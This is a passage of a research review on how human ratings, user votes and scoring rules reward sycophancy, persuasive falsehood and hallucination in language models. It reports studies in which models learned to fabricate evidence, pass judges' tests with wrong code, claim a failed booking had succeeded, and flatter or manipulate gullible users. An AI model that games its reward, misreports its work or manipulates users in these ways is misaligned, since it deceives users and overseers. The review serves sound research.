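In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models of the time. A separate group checked each text for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while false statements and misreported source material lowered it by much less.

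Effort probably explains part of this. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among crowdworkers was 0.94 on refusals, which are easy to see, and 0.64 on false statements, which someone has to look up. Bad grammar had no measurable effect on the ratings, but only because fewer than 1% of the texts contained any, so raters could rarely use fluency to choose between answers.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. They checked 300 of the 1,500 new texts themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers', leaving out refusals.

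| Tone of the text | False statements found by the researchers | False statements found by crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 12.5% of texts | 7.1% of texts |
| Ordinary | 20.3% | 4.3% |
| Authoritative | 24.6% | 2.2% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the texts where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 texts for each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three texts. They also knew what they were testing for. But neither problem easily explains the gap between 24.6% and 2.2%.

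The crowdworkers could have looked the facts up, and were instructed to use Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of texts, and their median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

Technical language did not mislead the raters in the same way. They reported about as many false statements in texts full of long words as in texts written for a child, while the researchers found fewer in the technical texts. Raters seem to trust an assertive tone more than signs of expertise.

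Overall ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Crowdworkers also preferred longer texts until the texts became repetitive, but a longer text often does contain more of what the reader wanted. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Both groups attributed this preference to the chatty, wordy style.

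This work gives less clear evidence on whether RLHF passes these preferences on to the policy. At the same rated quality, Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a Cohere model that had learned from preference scores in another way. The two models differed in many other respects, and Hosking and colleagues call the comparison preliminary.

### Agreement, and how firmly raters hold their views

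A model can also please a reader by agreeing with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, which are now several generations old. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from the data Anthropic had used to train reward models. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice from these features. It was correct for 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no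 feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters on 266 misconceptions. For each one, crowdworkers without internet access chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained why, and one that agreed convincingly. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the test measures whether raters can be misled, not whether they like being flattered. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had told a model to be sycophantic and kept the best of 4,096 attempts.

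The reward model behind Claude 2 had similar weaknesses. It scored agreement higher than a reasoned correction 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions, and higher than a bare correction 95% of the time across all of them. Optimising against it had mixed effects. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but two of three kinds decreased when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters can't be its only source.

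*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the explanation further by distinguishing undue agreement from agreement with a user who is right. The study used a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid, and applied it to three sets of human preferences, including Anthropic's. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, the size of the effect varied between datasets, and the largest preferences for validation often appeared where agreement was appropriate. This evidence suggests that raters reward undue agreement only in some cases, depending on the subject and on how the developers collected the ratings.

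The behaviour has persisted beyond the 2023 models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which models agreed 63.7% of the time when a user plainly stated a wrong belief, averaged over seven model families.

The studies so far assume that raters at least have a settled preference to report. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this assumption with a method from psychology. Fifty online participants chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer explaining that the name "morning star" came from the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, for being specific and accurate.

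The swap came after participants chose, so ordinary rating work would still have recorded their original choice. Since 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation, some may also have noticed the swap and said nothing. The result therefore shows that raters' reasons are not firm, but not that their choices are wrong. The experiment's figure for agreement with existing labels is more directly relevant to training. Participants agreed with the labels in Anthropic's data only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

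Wu also trained reward models after randomly reversing some of the labels. With half of them reversed, the labels carried no information about quality, but the correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. When such a reward model picked the best answer from increasingly large sets of up to 64, its own scores for the chosen answers rose steadily, but scores from a reward model trained on the original labels did not improve. The damage is hard to see at more realistic levels of corruption, since reversing 10% of the labels reduced the reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

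### Training against people's approval

Unlike these studies, Wen and colleagues trained a policy and then had new people judge the results, using the reading and programming tasks introduced earlier. The reading passages averaged 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the wrong option for each question was the most tempting one available.

The policies were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote on pairs of answers. For programming, they first watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation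 of 0.59 with a human verdict, compared with 0.63 for a second human's verdict and 0.49 for actual correctness.

The human judges were more careful than typical crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and dismissed ten after a practice round for poor accuracy or for accepting the model's arguments uncritically. They hired 20 students for the programming task and kept ten. Judges earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for an incorrect one. The judges did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

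| Training | Rise in approval | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column is the false acceptance rate, measured on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. The middle column may be more striking, because after training against the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible verdicts.

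The judges worked about as hard in both conditions. The readers used their full three minutes in each, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% of the judges in the first set-up, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. However, the programming figures come from only ten people and only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

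### What the convincing wrong answers looked like

One reading question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model used loose, general reasoning to defend the wrong option, that publishers would have more money. After training, it defended the same option with long quotations containing researchers' names, dates, and estimates of the gains from open access in the millions or billions of dollars a year. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. The quoted figures concerned national economies and had little to do with publishers' income, but a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

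The untrained model also made up evidence, but judges often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case the untrained model argued for one option and then drifted into arguing for the other, which a judge noticed at once. The trained model argued for the same option throughout, and its mistakes were more often subtle errors about cause and effect in an otherwise coherent argument.

In one pair of wrong programs, the version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the first test a judge wrote. The version from after training passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the judge wrote, so the judge approved the worse program. Training also made wrong programs harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled branches, so judges relied on running tests instead of following the logic. The trained model made fewer of the common mistakes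 that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Judges then assessed outputs for 160 of the original 250 problems. Correctness rose, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. The false acceptance rate increased far less than in the main runs. In the reading task, the reward did not depend on the argument, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and judges often said they were unsure.

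The control shows that more training does not by itself make wrong answers persuasive, and that the imperfect rewards caused most of the effect. A developer who chose between the two training methods by human approval would have picked the one that left correctness almost unchanged.

### Disputes over the reading task

The control shows that the reward mattered, but not that developers use rewards like these. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to build on the experiment, noticed odd results when they reran it, and went through the code. They published their objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

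Chandna and colleagues found that the reward models in the reading task were never given the passage. A reward model in that position can favour a plausible argument, but it cannot tell whether the argument fits the text. The policy received only part of the passage, because the code cut each one to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each resulting model gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Because such a model is guessing, training can only improve its arguments for the answer it gives.

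Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had gone from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment. The reward rose in both experiments, but with the passage available, a policy could get a higher reward by answering correctly.

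This seriously weakens the reading result, but the rerun covers only one of the three set-ups and changes several things at once. When the researchers reintroduced the missing-information problem while keeping the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They take this as a sign that the original result was fragile, which seems fair. However, it fits poorly with their other claim, that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking. If the reward in that run rose while accuracy hardly changed, the run would still count as reward hacking under the broader definition.

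Chandna and colleagues also did not repeat the part of the experiment that involved people. Their improved model was still wrong on 28% of questions. Nobody has measured how often human judges would approve those wrong answers, which could be more convincing than the earlier model's errors even though there are fewer of them.

A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They also say that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that flaws in the reward were part of the design. A reader commented that the original paper had presented its method as standard practice and contrasted it with studies that designed their rewards to be hacked.

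The reply is stronger on the first point than on the second. Real raters often can't consult the sources behind an answer, and Lang and colleagues' theory concerns that situation. However, judges in the earlier research that Wen and colleagues were following had a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. On the second point, a rater's lack of time doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer the question.

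The reading result is therefore best interpreted as a case in which the policy mostly can't produce right answers and the judge can't recognise them. In the previous section's worked example, training in this case improved only the presentation. Some hard-to-check tasks are like this, such as answering a question about a drug that no trial has studied. But the result provides little evidence about questions that a model could answer correctly if training rewarded it for doing so.

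The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not rerun this task, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

### Other raters and larger models

Raters at AI companies may do better or worse than the people in this experiment. Wen and colleagues' judges had training, a financial incentive to be right and up to ten minutes per item. Much public feedback comes from anonymous users, who the researchers estimate may spend about a minute. But a company could also hire specialists with access to sources, and the experiment did not compare judges of different ability. The judges also decided whether a single output was correct, while RLHF raters usually choose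 between two outputs. A rater who can't verify either answer may still notice when the two contradict each other.

Larger models could change the result in either direction. They know more, so they can produce the correct answer more often, and the rerun with Llama 3.1 suggests that this matters a great deal. But they also write more persuasively, and their remaining errors may be harder to spot. No published study appears to have repeated the full design, including the human judges, with a model close to the current frontier.

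*Machine Bullshit* (2025), the closest later result, compared the language of answers before and after RLHF. Training raised the share of answers given the top rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This agrees with Wen and colleagues' findings about style. The paper measured only the wording of answers, so it doesn't show how many people came to believe something false.

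Wen and colleagues' results do not require the models to have intended to deceive anyone, although the paper's title says that they "learn to mislead". The paper calls the behaviour "unintended sophistry", meaning that the developers did not intend it. Most of the time the reading model had no basis for knowing which answer was right, so its invented quotations are closer to hallucinations than to lies. The programming model was rewarded for passing simple tests, and people also check programs with simple tests. Programs that pass the tests used in training will therefore often pass people's tests too, even if the model has no representation of the person checking.

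The researchers used a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to try to identify wrong outputs from the models trained with RLHF, but it did little better than chance. In earlier research, a similar probe had almost perfectly identified the bad outputs of a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. The probe used on the RLHF models may have been too weak to find a signal that was there, or there may have been no signal because the model produced its right and wrong answers in the same way.

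## User approval and audience reactions as the reward

Paid raters are given instructions that usually mention accuracy, but users who tap the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's answer have none. A user may tap it because she thinks the answer is correct or kind, or because it is what she hoped to hear, and the training data records only the tap. Developers want this signal because it is free and because people keep using a product that pleases them.

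The user also has a stake in the answer. If she asks whether to quit her job, she may already have decided, and she rates the answer long before anyone knows how quitting turned out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can also learn to treat easily pleased users differently from everyone else, because users' messages reveal something about them. With annotators, the model normally knows nothing about the person who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

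### Simulated users who approved of harm

Williams and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Other language models simulated the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations.

| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
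|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To say the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Having tried it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The model almost always behaved well at the start, but it began giving harmful replies within a few rounds. However, the researchers had prompted the simulated users to reward such replies, and the researchers describe the advice scenario as unrealistic. The experiment shows that safety training gave little protection against a bad reward, but it does not show how often real users would reward harmful replies.

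In a second experiment, the researchers made only 2% of users in the therapy conversations easy to manipulate and gave those users background descriptions that hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm with these users and behaved properly with the rest, even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

An example with invented numbers shows why so few users are enough. Suppose the manipulable 2% approve of a harmful reply 90% of the time and an honest one 10% of the time, while everyone else approves of the harmful reply 10% of the time and the honest one 70% of the time. A model that is honest with everybody earns 68.8% approval, and one that is harmful with everybody earns 11.6%. A model that can tell the two groups apart, and is harmful only with the manipulable users, earns 70.4%. The reward therefore favours targeting, but a developer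 watching average approval could easily miss a gain of 1.6 percentage points.

Standard tests also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were manipulable, any difference in scores disappeared. Adding conventional safety data, up to 75% of the training set, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the model then stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

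When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, although training had never scored its reasoning. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. No real users took part. Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues' experiment with human judges as support, but those judges were paid to be accurate, and the reading half of that experiment is now much weaker evidence than it first seemed.

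### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, a milder version of the problem appeared in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

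OpenAI has not published the weights, but a small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while the user signal scores the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. If the user signal has 10% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.58 to 0.53. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.59 to 0.54, even though the primary signal still scores the frank answer higher.

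The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and usage, so this one largely measured the same thing as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy by name. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the users' approval and released the update. It later said this was the wrong call.

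By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This is the best-documented case from a real product, but the explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company has not published a comparison with the same update without the users' votes, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed. In its earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help where users come to regret advice, but less where they stay satisfied with a false belief. OpenAI also promised to change how it makes launch decisions, by testing for sycophancy before release and blocking a launch over poor behaviour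 even when the A/B test looks good.

### When a reward favours agreement

OpenAI could say only that the votes had "likely" amplified the shift. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimising a reward makes a model agree more with users who are wrong. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard training pushes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If p is the share of answers that agree with the user's mistake before training, that share changes by

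p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ and m₀ are the average multipliers for agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time, with m₁ = 1.5 and m₀ = 1. Then Z is 1.1 and agreement rises by about 7 percentage points, to 27%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 1.5%. The same flaw in the reward therefore does most damage on questions where the model was already wavering.

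The researchers tested how often rewards favour agreement with the user by taking factual questions and adding either a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Because those answers had been deliberately generated to agree or correct, the researchers also let a model answer freely and kept the highest-scoring of several attempts. As the number of attempts grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. Optimisation can therefore also reduce sycophancy if the reward favours correction.

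Shapira and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that raters who wrote the prompt may reward sycophancy more, because they are more likely to believe any mistaken claim it contains. If they are right, user votes are especially prone to this problem, since the voter nearly always wrote the prompt.

### Reactions in products since then

In its two accounts, OpenAI proposed changing how it uses feedback but did not say it would stop training on it. Meta has also trained on user reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts when users of the Meta AI chatbot will give a message a "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, so the model learned from a very small, self-selected set of approvals. Training combined this model's score with a helpfulness score, which was learned from expert annotators' comparisons, and a safety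 score.

More recent experience is less favourable. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a system for improving chatbots already in public use, trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. These predictions broadly agreed with the system's ordinary reward model about which chatbot was better. But after a failed experiment, the developers concluded that the predictions were too easy to exploit to use as a direct reward.

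Users often gave no thumbs-up to a clarifying question but rewarded the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor learned to score long answers above questions. They also tended to vote at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so it learned to give flattery high scores. The ratio of positive to negative votes differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so the predictor could partly score a conversation by its type. It also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages.

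The developers now use the predictions only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers. This exploits the predictor's weaknesses less, but it still selects for approval, and the same biases can affect which answers rank highest.

### Winning over an audience

A chatbot's user at least wants help with something, while an advertiser only needs the audience to choose the product. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members with different biographies, who compared two messages, explained their thoughts and picked one. One method trained the models on the messages that most of the audience preferred, and another also trained them to predict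 the audience's comments.

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even contest, so 6.3% means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests against the untrained one. The increases in falsehood are relative to starting rates that were mostly low. These are the results for models trained on both choices and comments:

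| Task | Model | Contests won after training | False or misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The 14% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches among the 1,024 products tested. The 6.3% sales gain comes from a different version of Llama, trained on choices alone, whose deception rose by 5.7%. The election figures combine a gain by Llama with an increase in falsehood by Qwen. Only the two social media figures come from the same model trained the same way. In that task, however, Llama became more truthful as it won more contests.

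El and Zou used GPT-4o to identify false messages by comparing each one with the source text, and averaged three runs. They also labelled 100 messages by hand, 20 for each type of harm, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 88. That is reasonable agreement, but when only 1% or 2% of messages are false, even a low rate of false alarms could account for much of the count, and 20 messages are too few to estimate that rate.

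One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The simulated audience saw the messages without the source texts, so it couldn't penalise invented details. Lang and colleagues' theory of raters with partial information covers this situation.

The effect on falsehood also depends on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and similar attributes instead of with biographies, the trained models won at least as often on average. Misleading sales pitches still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average, and social media disinformation rose in only one of four cases. The experiments compare trained models with untrained ones but not with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages, so some of the added falsehood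 may come from fine-tuning itself. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while barely selling better, which fits that explanation.

People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, close to its success rate with the simulated audience. The comparisons did not test whether people rewarded the false descriptions.

### Persuasion and accuracy with real people

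Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured persuasion on a far larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models and reported their opinions before and after. A search-enabled language model rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from these conversations. In a validation sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

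In one study, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the listener's opinion. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate successful conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points, with no clear gain in persuasion.

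The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy was small when the researchers optimised for persuasion directly. It was larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI had made many undisclosed changes between the two versions, so this comparison can't show that a reward for pleasing or persuading people caused the drop.

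The number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive a model was. Telling models to supply facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade, but it also made them less accurate, especially the most persuasive models. Under this instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. Under other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Falsehoods do not seem to have been more persuasive than truths. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

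A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), also attributes AI's advantage to how much information it can supply quickly. World championship debaters and professional canvassers were less persuasive than AI systems, but after coaching, expert humans could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

In the most persuasive set-ups of the 2025 study, models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The averages across all set-ups were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. This works out to between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive set-ups, compared with about one overall. Listeners seem to have responded to the amount of evidence without being able to check it, so optimising for their reactions can reduce accuracy even if no single falsehood is more convincing than the truth.

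### Public votes as a target

Companies compete for user approval on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, visitors vote without knowing which models wrote the answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies privately tested many variants there before a release and published only the best result. Meta had the most private variants in the data, although the study covered the period when Meta launched Llama 4.

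This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and chance typically moves each score by 10 points. The highest-scoring variant will appear about 15 points better than it is. If the variants do differ, the company releases the one voters like most, whatever their reason. The study also found that Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones, which gave the developers of closed models more training data. It warned of overfitting to the leaderboard.

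*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users on typical questions. That goes further than these findings support, because private testing and unequal data would distort a leaderboard even if every voter were an expert. Wen and colleagues' disputed reading task provides more direct evidence, since training against a reward model built from Arena votes made wrong answers more convincing to human judges.

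## Why a confident answer scores better than an admission of doubt

Audiences and voters reward false claims partly because they don't notice the claims are false. A grader with a complete answer key can also encourage false claims if its scoring rule gives no credit for admitting doubt. Most tests for language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rule helps explain why training hasn't eliminated hallucinations.

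DeepSeek-V3, an open model, gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under the usual scoring rule a guess gets about 0.003 points on average, while admitting ignorance gets 0.

### What a wrong answer should cost

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model whose best answer has a probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this rule, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits doubt.

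"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers to open-ended requests on a ten-point scale, but its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose between models and training methods. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account of the argument, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers applies the same scoring rule directly during training.

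The errors begin in the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that the model will make some false statements even if its training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, but the usual scoring rule discourages this. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), makes the same two-part argument.

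Their proposed repair is to choose a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's own example gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A model that is 60% likely to be right then loses 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2.

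| Chance of being right | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 1 (t = 0.5) | Errors cost 3 (t = 0.75) | Errors cost 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |

The idea is old. The engineer C. K. Chow published a similar rule for automatic classifiers in 1970, and several national exams have penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the confidence threshold, t, so that the same model can answer more or less readily as required. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a rescaled version in which a right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t (0.15 and 0.85 points at t = 0.85). The rescaling doesn't change when a model should answer. The paper also notes that the rule gives a model an incentive to judge its chances well but doesn't ensure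 that it can.

Models often ignore the stated penalty for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty in the prompt and found that models kept answering difficult science and general knowledge questions even when this drove their scores far below zero. Their stated confidence barely changed, which is sensible, since a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But they didn't use that confidence to decide whether to answer. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), scores improved when the researchers made that decision for the models, withholding answers whose stated confidence fell below the threshold set by the penalty. The paper also describes an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, who trained a single model to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated and found that it responded only weakly. Training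 a separate model for each penalty worked better, at least when the penalties were high.

### Penalties without an answer key

To charge for wrong answers, a judge has to know which answers are wrong. Suppose it accepts every right answer but has a false acceptance rate of f. A wrong answer now earns a point with probability f and pays the penalty only the rest of the time. Answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds

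(t − f)/(1 − f).

With the 3-point penalty and a judge that accepts half of the wrong answers, the model scores best by answering when it is more than 50% sure, instead of 75%. If the judge accepts more than three quarters of wrong answers, even a guess that is certain to be wrong scores better on average than "I don't know".

The penalty also weakens as the policy becomes more convincing. If the judges in Wen and colleagues' reading task had imposed the 3-point penalty, the confidence needed to justify answering would have dropped from about 58% to 28% as their false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 65%. A developer could restore the 75% threshold by raising the penalty to about 10.5 points per detected error. But this requires knowing the false acceptance rate, which changes during training, and the heavier penalty would also apply to correct answers that a stricter judge rejected by mistake.

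A judge that can't identify wrong answers can still recognise a confident tone, but its reward for tone won't depend on whether the answer is right. If it rewards confidence, the policy learns to assert everything, and if it penalises confidence, the policy learns to hedge everything, including answers it reliably gets right.

Reward models tend to prefer confident answers, as human raters do. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested this by attaching either a high or a low confidence score to the same answer. Every reward model tested favoured the version with high stated confidence, though to different degrees, even when the answer was marked as the worse of a pair. Because the answer was the same in both versions, its quality can't explain the preference. These reward models are now old, however, and a numerical score is an unusually explicit way to state confidence. The paper also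 found that models trained with RLHF overstated their confidence on five sets of questions, covering counting, school maths, science, professional knowledge and common misconceptions.

### Calibration before and after training

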